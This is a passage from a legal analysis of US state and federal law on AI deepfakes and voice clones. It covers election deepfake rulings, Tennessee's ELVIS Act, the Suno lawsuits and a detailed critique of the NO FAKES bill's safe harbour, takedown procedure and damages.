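In Montana, a political group run by former legislator Dan Bartel mailed doctored pictures of politicians holding pride flags and wearing pronoun badges. A 2025 state law restricts election deepfakes within 60 days of voting but exempts satire. *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that the state's commissioner of political practices dismissed complaints about the mailers because they were "humorous or outlandish" enough to be satire. Judge Susan Watters still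 granted a preliminary injunction on 16 September 2026, finding that the challengers were likely to win. *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that the order stops state officials from policing advertisements by Bartel and his group. A satire exemption is of limited use to speakers who must first answer a formal complaint and depend on an official to recognize their work as satire.

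Minnesota can still enforce its 2023 ban on political deepfakes while a lawsuit challenging it proceeds. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the Eighth Circuit refused an injunction in February 2026 because the state legislator who asked for one had waited 16 months, so the ruling does not endorse the ban.

### Deception, control and labels

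A ban on deception protects audiences from false beliefs, while a right to control one's portrayal protects the person portrayed, even if nobody is fooled. If a senator approves a fake video of herself rescuing a child from a river, the video deceives voters but does not violate her rights. If a comedian puts an obviously artificial copy of her in a sketch without her permission, the sketch deceives nobody but would violate a right to control her portrayal.

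The First Amendment limits both kinds of law. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court held that even a deliberate lie can be protected speech. Traditional exceptions require more than falsehood. For fraud, someone must have relied on the lie and been harmed by it. A public official suing for defamation must prove that the speaker knew a damaging statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was.

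Giving people control over their likenesses is harder to justify when the speech deceives no one and concerns public affairs. Calvert cites *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), in which the Supreme Court protected a fake liqueur advertisement that portrayed the preacher Jerry Falwell as a drunk who had lost his virginity to his mother. Falwell had plainly not agreed to the ad, but readers could not reasonably take it for fact.

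Some viewers will take the clip in Case B for fact, so *Hustler* does not fully protect the user. If the senator has a claim, it should be for defamation or false light. A publicity claim would let her avoid proving that the user misled people knowingly or recklessly. The Supreme Court separated the two kinds of claim in *Zacchini*, describing publicity rights as having little to do with feelings or reputation.

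Requiring labels may be a compromise, since users can still publish a clip and viewers learn that it is fake, but it also forces speakers to say something, which raises its own free speech problem. AB 2839 allowed satire only with a notice of manipulation, in type so large that it could fill the screen. Judge Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California concluded that a compulsory notice "would kill the joke". Hawaii required a citation to the original footage and a label that stayed on screen for the whole video, in letters at least as large as any other text.

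A small caption below the video, or a marker in the file's data, would burden a satirist much less than California's notice. Mendez's objection to the notice's size would not apply to either. His broader objection to compelled speech might still apply, because he applied strict scrutiny to the notice and rejected the state's comparison with campaign finance disclosures.

Even a voluntary label can disappear when a clip spreads. Kohls had marked his video as parody, but Elon Musk shared it with his followers on X without saying it was parody. Kohls could still use the label to show that he had not meant to deceive anyone, but it would not inform people who saw only Musk's post.

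States have more freedom to require factual disclosures in advertising, so a state could probably make the drinks company in Case A disclose that the singer's voice is synthetic. The company would still owe the singer for using her voice.

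## State laws that protect the voice and digital replicas

In the Lovo case, Judge Oetken had to apply a New York statute first passed in 1903 to two AI voice clones. Since 2024, several states have changed their laws to explicitly cover imitation by software. Tennessee's act is the broadest of the well-known ones because it covers imitated voices and applies to both the people who publish them and the companies that supply the tools. California, New York and Illinois have narrower rules on replicas and separate rules on what a performer can sign away.

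### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee had protected names, photographs and likenesses since 1984. The Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2091* (2024) extended that protection to voices and renamed the statute the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act. The changes took effect on 1 July 2024.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act defines a voice as a sound that is "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether it contains the person's actual voice or a simulation. Midler and Waits had to show that their voices were distinctive and widely known, but the Act requires only that listeners can identify the speaker. A teacher whose pupils recognise her voice therefore has the same right as a star. The Act does not mention artificial intelligence, and Latham & Watkins' *The ELVIS Act* notes that it also covers human soundalikes.

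The Act's advertising clause makes a person liable for knowingly using someone's name, photograph, voice or likeness without consent to advertise, sell or raise funds. The drinks company in Case A would be liable under it. Johnny Cash's estate has already brought a similar claim against Coca-Cola, though that case doesn't involve AI. The estate alleges that an advertising agency hired a Cash tribute singer to make a college football commercial sound as close to Cash as possible (Bloomberg Law, *Johnny Cash's Estate Sues Coke Over Ad Seeming to Use His Voice*, 2025).

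The publishing clause, which has no such link to selling, covers anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public knowing that the person did not authorise it. JD Supra's *Tennessee Expands Right-of-Publicity Statute to Cover AI-Generated Deepfakes* notes that ordinary users are liable only for commercial uses, but the statute's text is less clear about publishers and toolmakers.

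Tennessee's ELVIS Act may cover noncommercial fakes of a person's voice but not of their image. Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Redline Elvis Act* (2024), a marked-up copy of the full statute, shows that legislators kept the 1984 definition of "likeness", which is the use of a person's image "for commercial purposes", but put no such limit in the new definition of voice. Read literally, the publishing clause covers someone who posts a fake recording of a colleague out of spite, but not someone who posts a fake picture of her.

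### The tool clause

The tool clause applies to anyone who makes available software or any other technology or service whose "primary purpose or function" is producing the photograph, voice or likeness of "a particular, identifiable individual". The supplier must also know that the person did not authorise it to make the likeness available.

This describes a hobbyist who fine-tunes an image model on one actress and posts it for download without her permission. It probably also describes a voice like Lovo's "Kyle Snow", if a court treats each voice in the menu as a separate tool. A general-purpose model is furthest from this description, because imitating any one person is a tiny part of what it does.

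Voice-cloning apps that accept any recording are harder to classify. A plaintiff can argue that every clip imitates a particular person, while the operator can reply that it did not build the app to imitate anyone in particular. The operator has the better reading, because it can hardly know that someone refused permission if it has never heard of them. The operator of an app like Reface cannot use that defence, because it chose the people in its catalogue.

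Lawyers also disagree about what makes a purpose "primary". Proskauer's *The King Is Back in the Digital Era* suggests that some litigants will point to the purpose the developer advertises, while others will argue that the law covers only tools that exist exclusively and intentionally to break it. The second reading is too narrow, because "primary" does not mean "only" and the clause also covers a tool's function. A company that markets its app as a novelty toy could still be liable if nearly all its customers use it to copy one singer. The law firm WSGR advises AI companies to prohibit unauthorised likenesses in their terms and to market their tools carefully.

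Latham & Watkins calls the publishing and tool clauses a new form of secondary liability, meaning responsibility for someone else's violation. The tool clause is broader than that because its text does not require any user to have broken the law, so a supplier could be liable for offering the tool before anyone misuses it.

No court appears to have interpreted the clause yet, but a pending suit may require one to. Elvis Presley's estate sued Suno, the AI music generator, in a federal court in California on 6 November 2026. The estate relies on all three liability clauses, according to a legal analysis written by ChatGPT-6 and presented in *Elvis & Eminem v. Suno* (Hetzscholdt, 2026).

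The estate submitted almost 50 recordings that it says infringe Presley's likeness and the plaintiffs' copyrights. It describes the voice in them as "readily identifiable" as Presley's (So, 2026, *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee's ELVIS Act*). Suno said in a statement that it does not allow prompts for specific artists' names and that outside firms help it screen uploaded audio and lyrics (Henderson, 2026, *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*).

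The musicians led by Jason Isbell give a different account of Suno's filters in their own *Class Action Complaint*. They say typing only "buddy guy" produced a song called "Stone Blues in My Shoes", with vocals that evoked the blues singer's timbre and phrasing. They also allege that Suno encourages paid marketing partners to advertise this ability. In September 2026, Suno released v6, a model it says it trained only on licensed music. Houghton reports that, according to the amended complaint, v6 still accepts artists' names and put Willie Colón's name into the lyrics of a salsa track.

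If these allegations are true, imitating musicians is one of Suno's functions. The estate would still have to show that it is the primary one, and that the clause can apply to a service that imitates thousands of people and also writes birthday songs. The publishing clause helps the estate more because it has no primary-purpose requirement. The dispute would then be about whether Suno made Presley's voice available to the public by delivering a song to one customer, and whether Suno knew.

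### Exceptions, remedies and who may sue

The ELVIS Act has exceptions for news, comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, and for fleeting or incidental uses. A film may also portray a person as themselves, unless its makers intend to pass it off as an authentic recording and succeed. That exception covers only audiovisual works, so it would not protect a song in a cloned voice.

All the exceptions begin with the words "to the extent such use is protected by the First Amendment", which makes them nearly circular, since the Constitution would protect those uses anyway. Before 2024, Tennessee allowed the use of a name, photograph or likeness in news and sports coverage without this condition. News and sports broadcasters can no longer rely on the statute alone and must win the constitutional argument, which is uncertain because there are competing tests. The 2024 amendment also made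 advertising media, such as newspapers and billboard owners, liable for unauthorised advertisements that they reasonably should have known about, not just those they actually knew about.

A successful plaintiff recovers actual losses and the defendant's profits. The Act sets no minimum award, so it is much less useful to a teacher than to a star. Members of the armed forces can recover three times the normal amount plus legal fees. Violations are also misdemeanours, and courts can seize the "instrumentalities" used to commit them. If a trained model counts as an instrumentality, losing it could cost an AI company far more than damages would.

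The person imitated can sue, and so can their heirs. A record company can also sue if it has an exclusive recording contract with the singer or an exclusive licence to distribute the singer's recordings. This helps singers who cannot afford a lawsuit. But the right to sue over a voice does not by itself let the company license it, so a Tennessee singer could still object to a clone that her label had approved. The Isbell plaintiffs likewise argue, about Suno's deals with Warner Music Group and other companies, that a licence for recordings does not cover the artist's identity.

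The right lasts for ten years after death and then continues until the heirs go two years without using the identity commercially. The 2024 amendment counts the commercial availability of a recording as use. A singer's voice right may therefore never expire if their albums stay on streaming services, which is how Presley's estate can sue 49 years after his death.

### California, New York and Illinois

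California's newest replica right, created by Assembly Bill 1836, protects people who have died. Since January 2025, anyone who produces or distributes a digital replica of a dead personality in a film or sound recording without the heirs' consent is liable for at least $10,000. The right lasts 70 years and applies only to people whose identity had commercial value when they died or because of their death. Living Californians still depend on section 3344 and the judge-made claim from *Midler*, so a dead singer's estate has clearer statutory protection against a cloned voice than a living singer has. Senate Bill 683, passed in 2025, gives living people a faster remedy by letting courts order a defendant to stop within two business days.

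New York also started by protecting dead performers. Its 2021 statute gives their heirs a claim over digital replicas for 40 years, but only if the performer lived in New York at death and died on or after 29 May 2021. The original version covered scripted films and live musical performances, and a producer could avoid liability by including a conspicuous notice that the heirs had not authorised the replica. An amendment signed in December 2025 strengthened the requirement for the heirs' consent. The Isbell plaintiffs, who sued after that amendment, still plead the replica claim only for scripted works and live music.

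A separate New York law, in force since June 2026, requires advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers", meaning AI-generated figures that viewers would not recognise as any real performer. An advertiser must label an invented model in a clothing advertisement, for example. The law would not help the singer in Case A, because it does not cover clones of famous voices and it exempts audio advertisements.

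Illinois amended its Right of Publicity Act in 2024 to cover digital replicas that a reasonable person would believe to be the real individual. A person who distributes a recording or film to the public is liable if they know it contains an unauthorised replica. Someone who helps or induces another person's violation after learning of it is also liable. Unlike Tennessee's tool clause, this rule depends on what the supplier knows about a particular violation, not on the tool's purpose. The supplier of a general-purpose voice app could therefore be liable if it continued to serve a customer it knew to be cloning a singer illegally, while the supplier of a single-purpose tool might escape liability until it learned of such a violation.

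Illinois musicians have another claim that may cover training itself. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires written consent before a company collects a "voiceprint", a measurement of a voice that can identify the speaker. Isbell's complaint and the *Woulard v Suno Complaint* (2025) allege that Suno made voiceprints from musicians' recordings without consent. Isbell's complaint adds that Suno asks its own users to consent to biometric processing before they save a voice. Suno can argue that numbers used to learn how music sounds are not voiceprints unless they can identify the singer.

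| State | Voice covered | Simulation covered | Private persons covered | Duration after death | Tool makers reached | Minimum damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | Yes | Yes, by statute | Yes | 10 years, then while in commercial use | Yes, if imitation is the tool's primary purpose or function | None |
| California | Yes | By judge-made law for the living and by statute for the dead | Yes while alive; after death only if the identity had commercial value | 70 years | No specific clause | $750; $10,000 for replicas of the dead in films and recordings |
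| New York | Yes | By Oetken's reading for the living and by statute for dead performers | Yes while alive; after death only performers and people with commercial value | 40 years, for deaths since 29 May 2021 | No specific clause | None for the living; $2,000 for the dead |
| Illinois | Yes | Yes, by statute | Yes | 50 years | Only for helping a violation they know about | $1,000 |

Arkansas also extended its publicity statute to AI simulations of a person's voice and likeness in 2025, and Montana created a property right in name, voice and likeness. Utah's 2025 amendment is the closest to Tennessee's tool clause, since it covers people who distribute tools intended mainly for unauthorised commercial imitation. Because coverage depends on the supplier's intent, an app's marketing and internal plans would probably matter more in Utah than how customers use the app.

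### Banning the replica or policing the contract

All these replica rights let a person sue someone who copied them without permission. They do little to protect an actor who gave permission in a contract she had no real power to negotiate. California, New York and Illinois passed contract rules for that situation in 2024.

California's Assembly Bill 2602 concerns contracts for personal or professional services. It makes a clause unenforceable if three things are true together:

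- The clause allows a digital replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
- It does not describe the intended uses of the replica with reasonable specificity.
- Neither a lawyer nor a union represented the person in agreeing to replica rights, in the ways the statute specifies.

The protection is weaker than it appears because a producer has to avoid only one of these conditions. A clause is valid if it is specific or if the actor's lawyer negotiated it properly. If the clause is invalid, the producer has no consent, but the statute provides no damages, so the actor must bring a publicity claim to recover anything. The New York and Illinois rules work much the same way.

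The two kinds of law therefore protect different people. Suppose a production company hires an unrepresented actress for one day and has her sign a release for replicas in any future film. California's contract rule would let her object when the company replaces her with a replica. In Tennessee, she has a strong property right, but the statute makes it "freely assignable" and sets no special conditions for signing it away. If the company had copied her from an old interview, California's contract rule would not help her because there would be no contract, but Tennessee's publishing clause would give her a claim.

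A state needs both a right against unauthorized digital replicas and rules for the contracts that authorize them, because a company can avoid the contract rules by never asking for permission. If a state has only the replica right, companies can obtain permission through standard forms, as television producers already do with contestants' releases.

### One song in several states

Suppose a fan clones a living singer's voice, writes a new ballad for it and posts the song free, without advertisements. In New York the singer probably has no claim, because the statute for living people covers only advertising and trade. In Illinois she may have one if the fan knew the song contained an unauthorised replica. The wording of Tennessee's publishing clause covers the song, although the fan could raise a First Amendment defence. In California the claim depends on whether the fan's enjoyment or new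 followers count as an advantage.

The fan has published one song in all four states at once, so the result depends on which state's law the court applies. A state court decides this under its own state's choice-of-law rules, and a federal court hearing a state-law claim normally applies the rules of the state where it sits. Many judges compare the states' connections to the dispute, such as where the plaintiff lives, where the defendant acted and where the harm occurred. A singer who lives in Nashville has a good argument for Tennessee law even if the fan lives in New York. The argument is weaker if the singer lives in New York and the fan in Nashville, though the ELVIS Act protects "every individual" and does not require the plaintiff to live in Tennessee.

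Courts have usually decided whether a right of publicity survives death by applying the law of the state where the person had their permanent home. Marilyn Monroe died in California, but her executors had told tax authorities that her home was New York. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit ruled that her successors could not claim otherwise, which left them without a right of publicity because New York did not then recognise one after death. Some legislatures have tried to avoid such results. Washington's statute applies wherever the person lived, and in 2014 the Ninth Circuit let Jimi Hendrix's heirs rely on it for sales in Washington, although his permanent home had been in New York.

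These rules complicate a nationwide suit. Suno argued that Isbell and the other three original plaintiffs could not sue under the laws of states where they did not live. Houghton reports that the musicians responded by adding living plaintiffs from ten more states and the estates of Colón and the soul singer Sam Moore. According to the plaintiffs, the right lasts 25 years after death in Puerto Rico, 40 in Florida, 60 in Ohio and 70 in Hawaii.

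Isbell's lawyers also have a fallback if the judge finds these laws too different to handle together. They would seek full class treatment for nine groups, including the Illinois and California musicians. For the Tennessee musicians, they would ask the court to decide only the common questions and leave the rest to later proceedings. Tennessee, which has the most ambitious voice statute, may therefore be one of the hardest states in which to finish a class action.

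In the Presley case, a Tennessee estate is suing Suno, a Massachusetts company, in California. Tennessee law is the natural choice for deciding whether the estate owns Presley's voice. It is a separate question whether Tennessee can also regulate a model built in Massachusetts and used everywhere. Suno may argue that the state is trying to control conduct outside its borders.

An AI company that serves the whole country cannot easily know in advance which state's rule will apply to a song. It can block certain voices for customers in Tennessee, but those customers can travel and their songs can spread. Following the strictest state's law everywhere is often the practical choice, which gives Tennessee's legislature some influence over what people in New York can generate.

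### Attempts to override state AI laws

Members of Congress and the White House have cited this kind of influence to argue against state regulation of AI in general. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing many AI laws for ten years. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee objected, partly because of her state's ELVIS Act. She and Senator Ted Cruz negotiated a five-year version that exempted laws on name, image, voice and likeness unless they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn then withdrew her support, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

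President Trump returned to the issue in December 2025 with an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. It also directed officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI rules, with exemptions for areas such as child safety and state governments' own use of AI. The order did not list likeness laws among the exemptions. But a president cannot repeal a state statute by order, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that the Constitution or an existing federal law overrides it.

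In March 2026, the White House made legislative recommendations that were more favourable to performers. It proposed a federal framework against unauthorised digital replicas and would have left states free to enforce general laws against AI companies. It also proposed that states not penalise AI developers when third parties use their models unlawfully.

On those terms, most of the ELVIS Act would have a good chance of surviving. Its advertising and publishing clauses are general laws because they apply equally to a tribute singer and a voice clone. The tool clause doesn't mention AI either, but a developer could argue that it penalizes developers for what their customers do. Tennessee could reply that it penalizes developers for their own conduct in supplying a tool built to imitate someone who never agreed. That reply is convincing for a model of one actress but much weaker for a general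 music generator. The Illinois rule against knowingly helping a violation is more vulnerable to the developer's objection, because it applies only when someone else has broken the law. Congress could settle the matter through the NO FAKES bill, which would create a federal replica right and specifies which state laws would survive.

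## The NO FAKES bill for a federal right

The NO FAKES bill, short for Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe, would create a federal right over a person's voice and visual likeness. Congress has not passed it. Its sponsors published a discussion draft in 2023 and introduced versions in 2024, 2025 and May 2026, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The current text is the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), which the Judiciary Committee rewrote in June.

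The bill is narrower than publicity law in that it covers only "highly realistic" digital replicas. It would not cover Bette Midler's human imitator, Samsung's robot or the names in Grammarly's Expert Review. It is broader in most other ways. It protects anyone, living or dead, famous or not, and it applies even if the person who publishes the replica is not selling anything.

### What each person would own

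The bill would give everyone the right to authorise digital replicas of themselves. The right would be property, but people could not sell it outright while alive, and creditors could not take it in bankruptcy. For replicas, the bill adopts Rothman's view that people should not be able to transfer their identities permanently. They could still license the right, even exclusively, for up to ten years at a time. The licence would have to be in writing and describe the intended uses with reasonable specificity. The committee deleted words that would have let an adult's agent sign the licence. A child's licence would need a court's approval, could last five years at most and would end when the child turned 18.

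California's contract rule allows a vague clause if the actor had a suitable lawyer. The NO FAKES bill would not, though it exempts licences governed by a union agreement that deals with replicas. The bill would also give a better remedy to the actress who signs a broad release for one day's work. If the release is invalid, she could claim damages from a studio that publishes her replica, because it would have no authorisation. The studio's best defence would be that it honestly believed the release was valid, since liability depends on knowledge.

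A replica made under a licence can stay in use after the ten-year limit, on the licence's terms. This makes sense for a film, which could otherwise become unlawful to stream when the star's contract ran out. But it also leaves a gap, because a company could spend the tenth year generating a large stock of performances to use later.

After a person dies, the right passes to their heirs for ten years. The heirs can renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they register with the Copyright Office and show recent authorised public use. As in Tennessee, a recording that is still on sale counts as use, so the heirs of almost any singer on a streaming service could keep renewing. Estates of people who died long ago could register too. New York law gave Marilyn Monroe's successors no right after her death, but they could hold a federal one until 2032.

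### Two forbidden acts

The bill forbids making an unauthorised replica available to the public, but not creating one. Donaldson (2026), in a summary for the law firm Holland & Knight, describes liability for people who "produce or distribute" replicas, but the bill's text covers only distribution. A fan could therefore have a cloned singer read a bedtime story at home without being liable. Posting a free ballad in that singer's voice, which is lawful in some states and perhaps not in others, would violate the federal right everywhere unless an exception or the First Amendment protected the song. The man in Case C sent his sexual image to a few acquaintances, which a court might not regard as making it available to the public.

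The other forbidden act is offering the public a product or service that meets any one of these conditions:

- Its primary design is to produce unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals".
- It has only limited commercially significant purpose or use apart from producing such replicas.
- The company, or someone working with it and with its knowledge, markets it as designed to produce them.

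The conditions closely follow the federal ban on tools for breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works.

An image model that a hobbyist has fine-tuned on one actress without her permission meets the first condition, as does an app built around a menu of famous singers who never agreed to be included. A voice-cloning app that accepts any recording does not, because its maker has not identified anyone. Lovo's "Kyle Snow" is harder to classify, since Lovo allegedly knew whose voice it was selling but its customers did not. The bill does not specify who must identify the person. A court should count the company's own knowledge, because otherwise a company could easily avoid the condition by selling a voice under a false name.

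The marketing condition can apply to a general-purpose product. If a music generator advertised songs in a named singer's voice, its operator could be liable even if customers mostly used it to make birthday songs. The Isbell plaintiffs' allegation about Suno's paid marketing partners would be relevant to this condition.

### The safe harbour for other tools

Subsection (d)(1)(A) is probably the most valuable provision for AI companies. It creates a safe harbour for products and services that meet none of the three conditions. A company that offers such a product would not be liable, directly or secondarily, for replicas that people publish with it. Training a model would not violate the bill, and neither would the model's ability to imitate someone.

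In Case A, the drinks company would be liable for its advertisement, but the operator of the voice-cloning app would not. The safe harbour has no exception for operators who know about a customer's misuse. Even if the singer wrote to the operator, named the drinks company and enclosed the advertisement, the operator could keep serving the company without becoming liable under the bill, although in Illinois it might be liable for knowingly helping.

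A safe harbour is reasonable for a developer that cannot foresee what millions of users will request. But an operator that runs the model on its own servers and knows which customer is cloning which singer could easily close that customer's account. The bill would be better if its safe harbour did not protect an operator with that knowledge.

The protection covers only liability for offering the tool, so an operator that puts an unauthorised replica in its own advertisement or public gallery should be liable for publishing it. The protection also applies only to claims under the bill, so some state claims remain available.

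### Knowledge and coincidence

An ordinary person or company is liable only if it knew it was dealing with an unauthorised replica or a forbidden tool, or deliberately avoided finding out. Someone who shares a fake video believing it to be real does not violate the bill. A platform's liability usually depends on a formal notice or a court order.

The committee added a rule that a publisher is not liable for a "purely coincidental" resemblance if the person either has no public recognition or has a voice or likeness without commercial value. If a studio generates a shopkeeper for a crowd scene and he happens to look like a dentist in Ohio, the dentist has no claim. If the shopkeeper looks like a well-known actor, the rule does not protect the studio. The studio can still argue that it didn't know about the resemblance, but this defence becomes much weaker once the actor complains.

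This matters in Case D because the radio host is well known and his voice has commercial value. Under the judge-made law of many states, the narration company could defend itself by showing that it had recorded another man who sounded like the host. Under the bill, that would not be enough. The company would probably rely on the safe harbour instead, since it did not design its narrator to copy a specifically identified person. The host would then have a claim against the company only over clips it publishes itself, such as its advertisements. Customers who publish narration in the disputed voice could also be liable once they knew that listeners heard it as the host's. The rule makes no allowance for the actor, who may lose work because he sounds like someone more famous.

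### Damages

A successful plaintiff receives a fixed sum or the actual damages plus the defendant's profits, whichever is greater.

| Defendant | For publishing a replica | For offering a forbidden tool |
|---|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work | $5,000 per product or service |
| A company that is not an online service | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per product or service |
| An online service that made a good-faith effort to comply | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per product or service |
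| An online service that made no such effort | $5,000 per display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work | $750,000 per product or service |

"Online service" here mainly means a platform for users' uploads, though search engines, app stores and others can qualify by registering an agent to receive notices. A service that made no good-faith effort would reach the $750,000 limit with 150 displays of one clip.

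The bill's fixed sums help people whose likenesses have no market price. Tennessee law gives a teacher a right over her likeness but no minimum award. Under the bill, she could recover $5,000 from a man who posted a fake of her, and she would also recover her legal fees if she won. A winning defendant would recover fees only if the court found that the plaintiff had sued in bad faith. As in Tennessee, a record company with an exclusive contract could sue on a singer's behalf.

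### Notice and takedown

The NO FAKES bill would create a notice-and-takedown procedure for replicas, similar to the one in copyright law, which does not cover imitated voices. The person depicted, or someone acting for them, would have to send the platform a signed notice that identifies the replica and its location and states a good-faith belief that the replica is unauthorised and that no exception applies. The platform would then have to remove the replica as soon as is technologically and practically feasible.

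A platform that hosts users' uploads must also use digital fingerprints to keep matching copies from returning. A digital fingerprint is an identifier calculated from a file and effectively unique to that file. The duty covers only copies that users upload after the platform has processed the notice, so copies already online need separate notices. If the platform uses an ordinary cryptographic hash as the fingerprint, it will also miss cropped or re-encoded clips, because a small change to the file produces a different hash. The bill imposes no wider duty to monitor uploads.

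The procedure applies to tools as well as clips. If a hobbyist posted an AI model of an actress on a platform, the actress could ask the platform to remove it instead of reporting every picture made with it. But people who had already downloaded the model would still have their copies.

A user who thinks the platform removed a clip by mistake can send a counter-notice. The user must sign it by hand in front of a notary, explain under penalty of perjury why the clip is lawful, give an address and telephone number, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The platform passes this information to the person who complained.

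Even then, the platform does not have to restore the clip. A platform that "opts to replace" the material must wait at least 14 days, and if the complainant sues in the meantime, the clip stays down. Copyright law gives platforms more reason to restore material, because a platform that ignores a valid counter-notice can lose its protection against a claim by the user.

Under the bill, platforms could not use Section 230, the general liability shield for online services, to avoid these claims. The bill would count as an intellectual property law, and Section 230 does not override such laws.

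### The senator's clip

The bill has five exceptions for speech:

- News, public affairs and sports coverage in which the replica is the subject or is materially relevant to it.
- Documentary, historical or biographical portrayals, even partly fictional ones, unless they give the false impression that the person really took part. A separate limit applies to replicas in music that accompanies a film.
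- Commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, if they are "bona fide" and the use is consistent with the public interest in them.
- Fleeting or negligible uses.
- Advertisements for works that qualify under the other exceptions, if the replica is relevant to the work's subject.

None of them protects a sexually explicit replica.

The user in Case B, who posts a fake clip of a senator auctioning her vote, should win under the satire exception. The condition about false impressions applies to the documentary exception, not to satire, so the clip does not lose protection just because some viewers mistake it for news. The senator would have to argue that the joke is not "bona fide", a term the bill does not define. If a court agreed with her, the user could still raise the First Amendment directly. The exception gives the user a more definite defense than Tennessee's list, which protects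 satire only to the extent that the Constitution already does.

Under the bill, labelling a replica as unauthorised or made with AI is not in itself a defence. This is sensible in Case A, where the singer complains that she never agreed to sell the drink. It is odder in Case B, although the user could still point to a label as evidence that he meant the clip as satire.

His difficulties are more likely to start with a takedown notice. Suppose he posts the clip ten days before an election and the senator's staff send the notice that evening. The platform removes the clip. He finds a notary and sends a counter-notice the next morning, but the platform cannot restore the clip until four or five days after the vote.

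The platform also has a financial reason to remove the clip. Suppose its lawyers think there is a 90% chance that the clip is protected satire. Leaving it up then carries a 10% chance of owing at least $25,000, an expected cost of at least $2,500 before legal fees, while the clip may earn a few dollars in advertising. Removing it costs almost nothing, because the bill gives the user no claim against the platform for doing so. The bill sets a lower award for a platform that reasonably believed a clip was not a digital replica, but not for one that knew it was a replica and reasonably believed it was satire.

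The bill imposes a penalty of at least $25,000 on a complainant who knowingly misrepresents that a replica is unauthorised, or who fails to consider the exceptions in good faith. That should deter a campaign from sending notices about every hostile joke. But the user would have to sue to collect the money, and a staff member who sincerely thought the clip was deceptive would owe nothing. The user faces the same penalty for a careless counter-notice.

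Anonymous satirists are especially exposed because someone who has sent a valid notice can ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering the platform to identify the person who posted the clip. If the papers are in order, the clerk must issue it without a judge first considering whether the clip is lawful. The complainant must swear to use the name only to protect rights under the bill, but still learns who the satirist is.

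### Which state laws would survive

The bill would displace state claims that protect a person's voice or likeness against digital replicas in expressive works, such as songs and films. But if a state already recognized a claim over digital replicas on 2 January 2025, the bill would preserve it. A separate clause does the same for claims against suppliers of products that can produce replicas. State laws on sexually explicit or election-related replicas would survive whatever their date.

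The cutoff date protects most of the best-known state laws. Tennessee's ELVIS Act and the newer replica rules in California and Illinois were all in force by then, and California's judge-made claim from *Midler* is older. For expressive works, the federal right would override the replica claims that Arkansas, Montana and Utah created later in 2025. This clause probably does not cover ordinary advertisements.

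AI companies would therefore not get one national rule. The federal safe harbour would protect a general-purpose music generator from federal claims, but Presley's estate could still argue in its suit against Suno that Tennessee's tool clause applies. This outcome is also in tension with the White House's March 2026 recommendation that states not penalise developers for what third parties do with their models. Even so, the RIAA's *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026), a statement by the record companies' trade group, cites support for the bill in the White House framework.

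A singer in Nashville could sue under federal law, Tennessee law, or both. She might bring a federal claim to get fixed damages and quick removals, and a Tennessee claim against the toolmaker that the federal safe harbour protects. A singer in a state with no replica law would have only the federal claim against that toolmaker's customers.

### The fight in the Senate

The entertainment industry and some makers of generative AI tools have backed the bill for years. IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers* (2026) lists Disney, Universal Music Group, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and OpenAI among the supporters when senators introduced it. The bill's safe harbour gives developers of general-purpose models a reason to support it.

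The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by a unanimous voice vote on 18 June 2026, although some members had doubts. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* (2026) reports that Republicans Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised First Amendment concerns, and Democrat Alex Padilla remarked on the obligations the bill would place on platforms.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had asked the committee not to advance the bill in its existing form. Two writers for EFF criticize the bill. Mullin (2026), in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News*, argues that it would make lawful speech easier to suppress. Trendacosta (2026), in *Tell Congress*, calls it "another layer of internet censorship" and says it fails to target the real privacy harms of AI replicas.

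On 30 September, Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, a lead sponsor, asked the full Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Cruz blocked it, although he had voted for the bill in committee. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), relaying a Politico report, describes his worry that the bill might apply to satire from sites like *The Onion* or the AI-generated videos that President Trump shares. Cruz offered to work with Blackburn on changes.

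Blackburn replied that the bill does not threaten free speech and would help fight online scams. Her Democratic co-sponsor Chris Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is", citing its hearings, technical review and committee work.

Neither reply answers the objection to takedowns. Coons points to how long senators have worked on the bill, which does not show that the text is right. Blackburn's scam example fits a fake celebrity advertisement, but a cloned voice in a private call to someone's grandmother is probably not "available to the public", and fraud is already illegal. Cruz's examples are not decisive either, because the satire exception should protect *The Onion* in court. The better objection is that few cases would get that far. The sponsors could answer much of this objection by requiring platforms to restore clips after a valid counter-notice, and by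 reducing damages for a platform that reasonably believed an exception applied. Neither change would weaken the singer's claim against the drinks company.

If the Senate and the House do not both pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

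## People and harms the right leaves out

Unless Congress passes the NO FAKES bill, a person who is not famous and finds a fake of herself online has to rely on her state's publicity law or on laws against particular harms such as fraud and sexual abuse.

### Six kinds of harm

Publicity law deals well with two of the main harms that AI likenesses cause, and badly with most of the rest.

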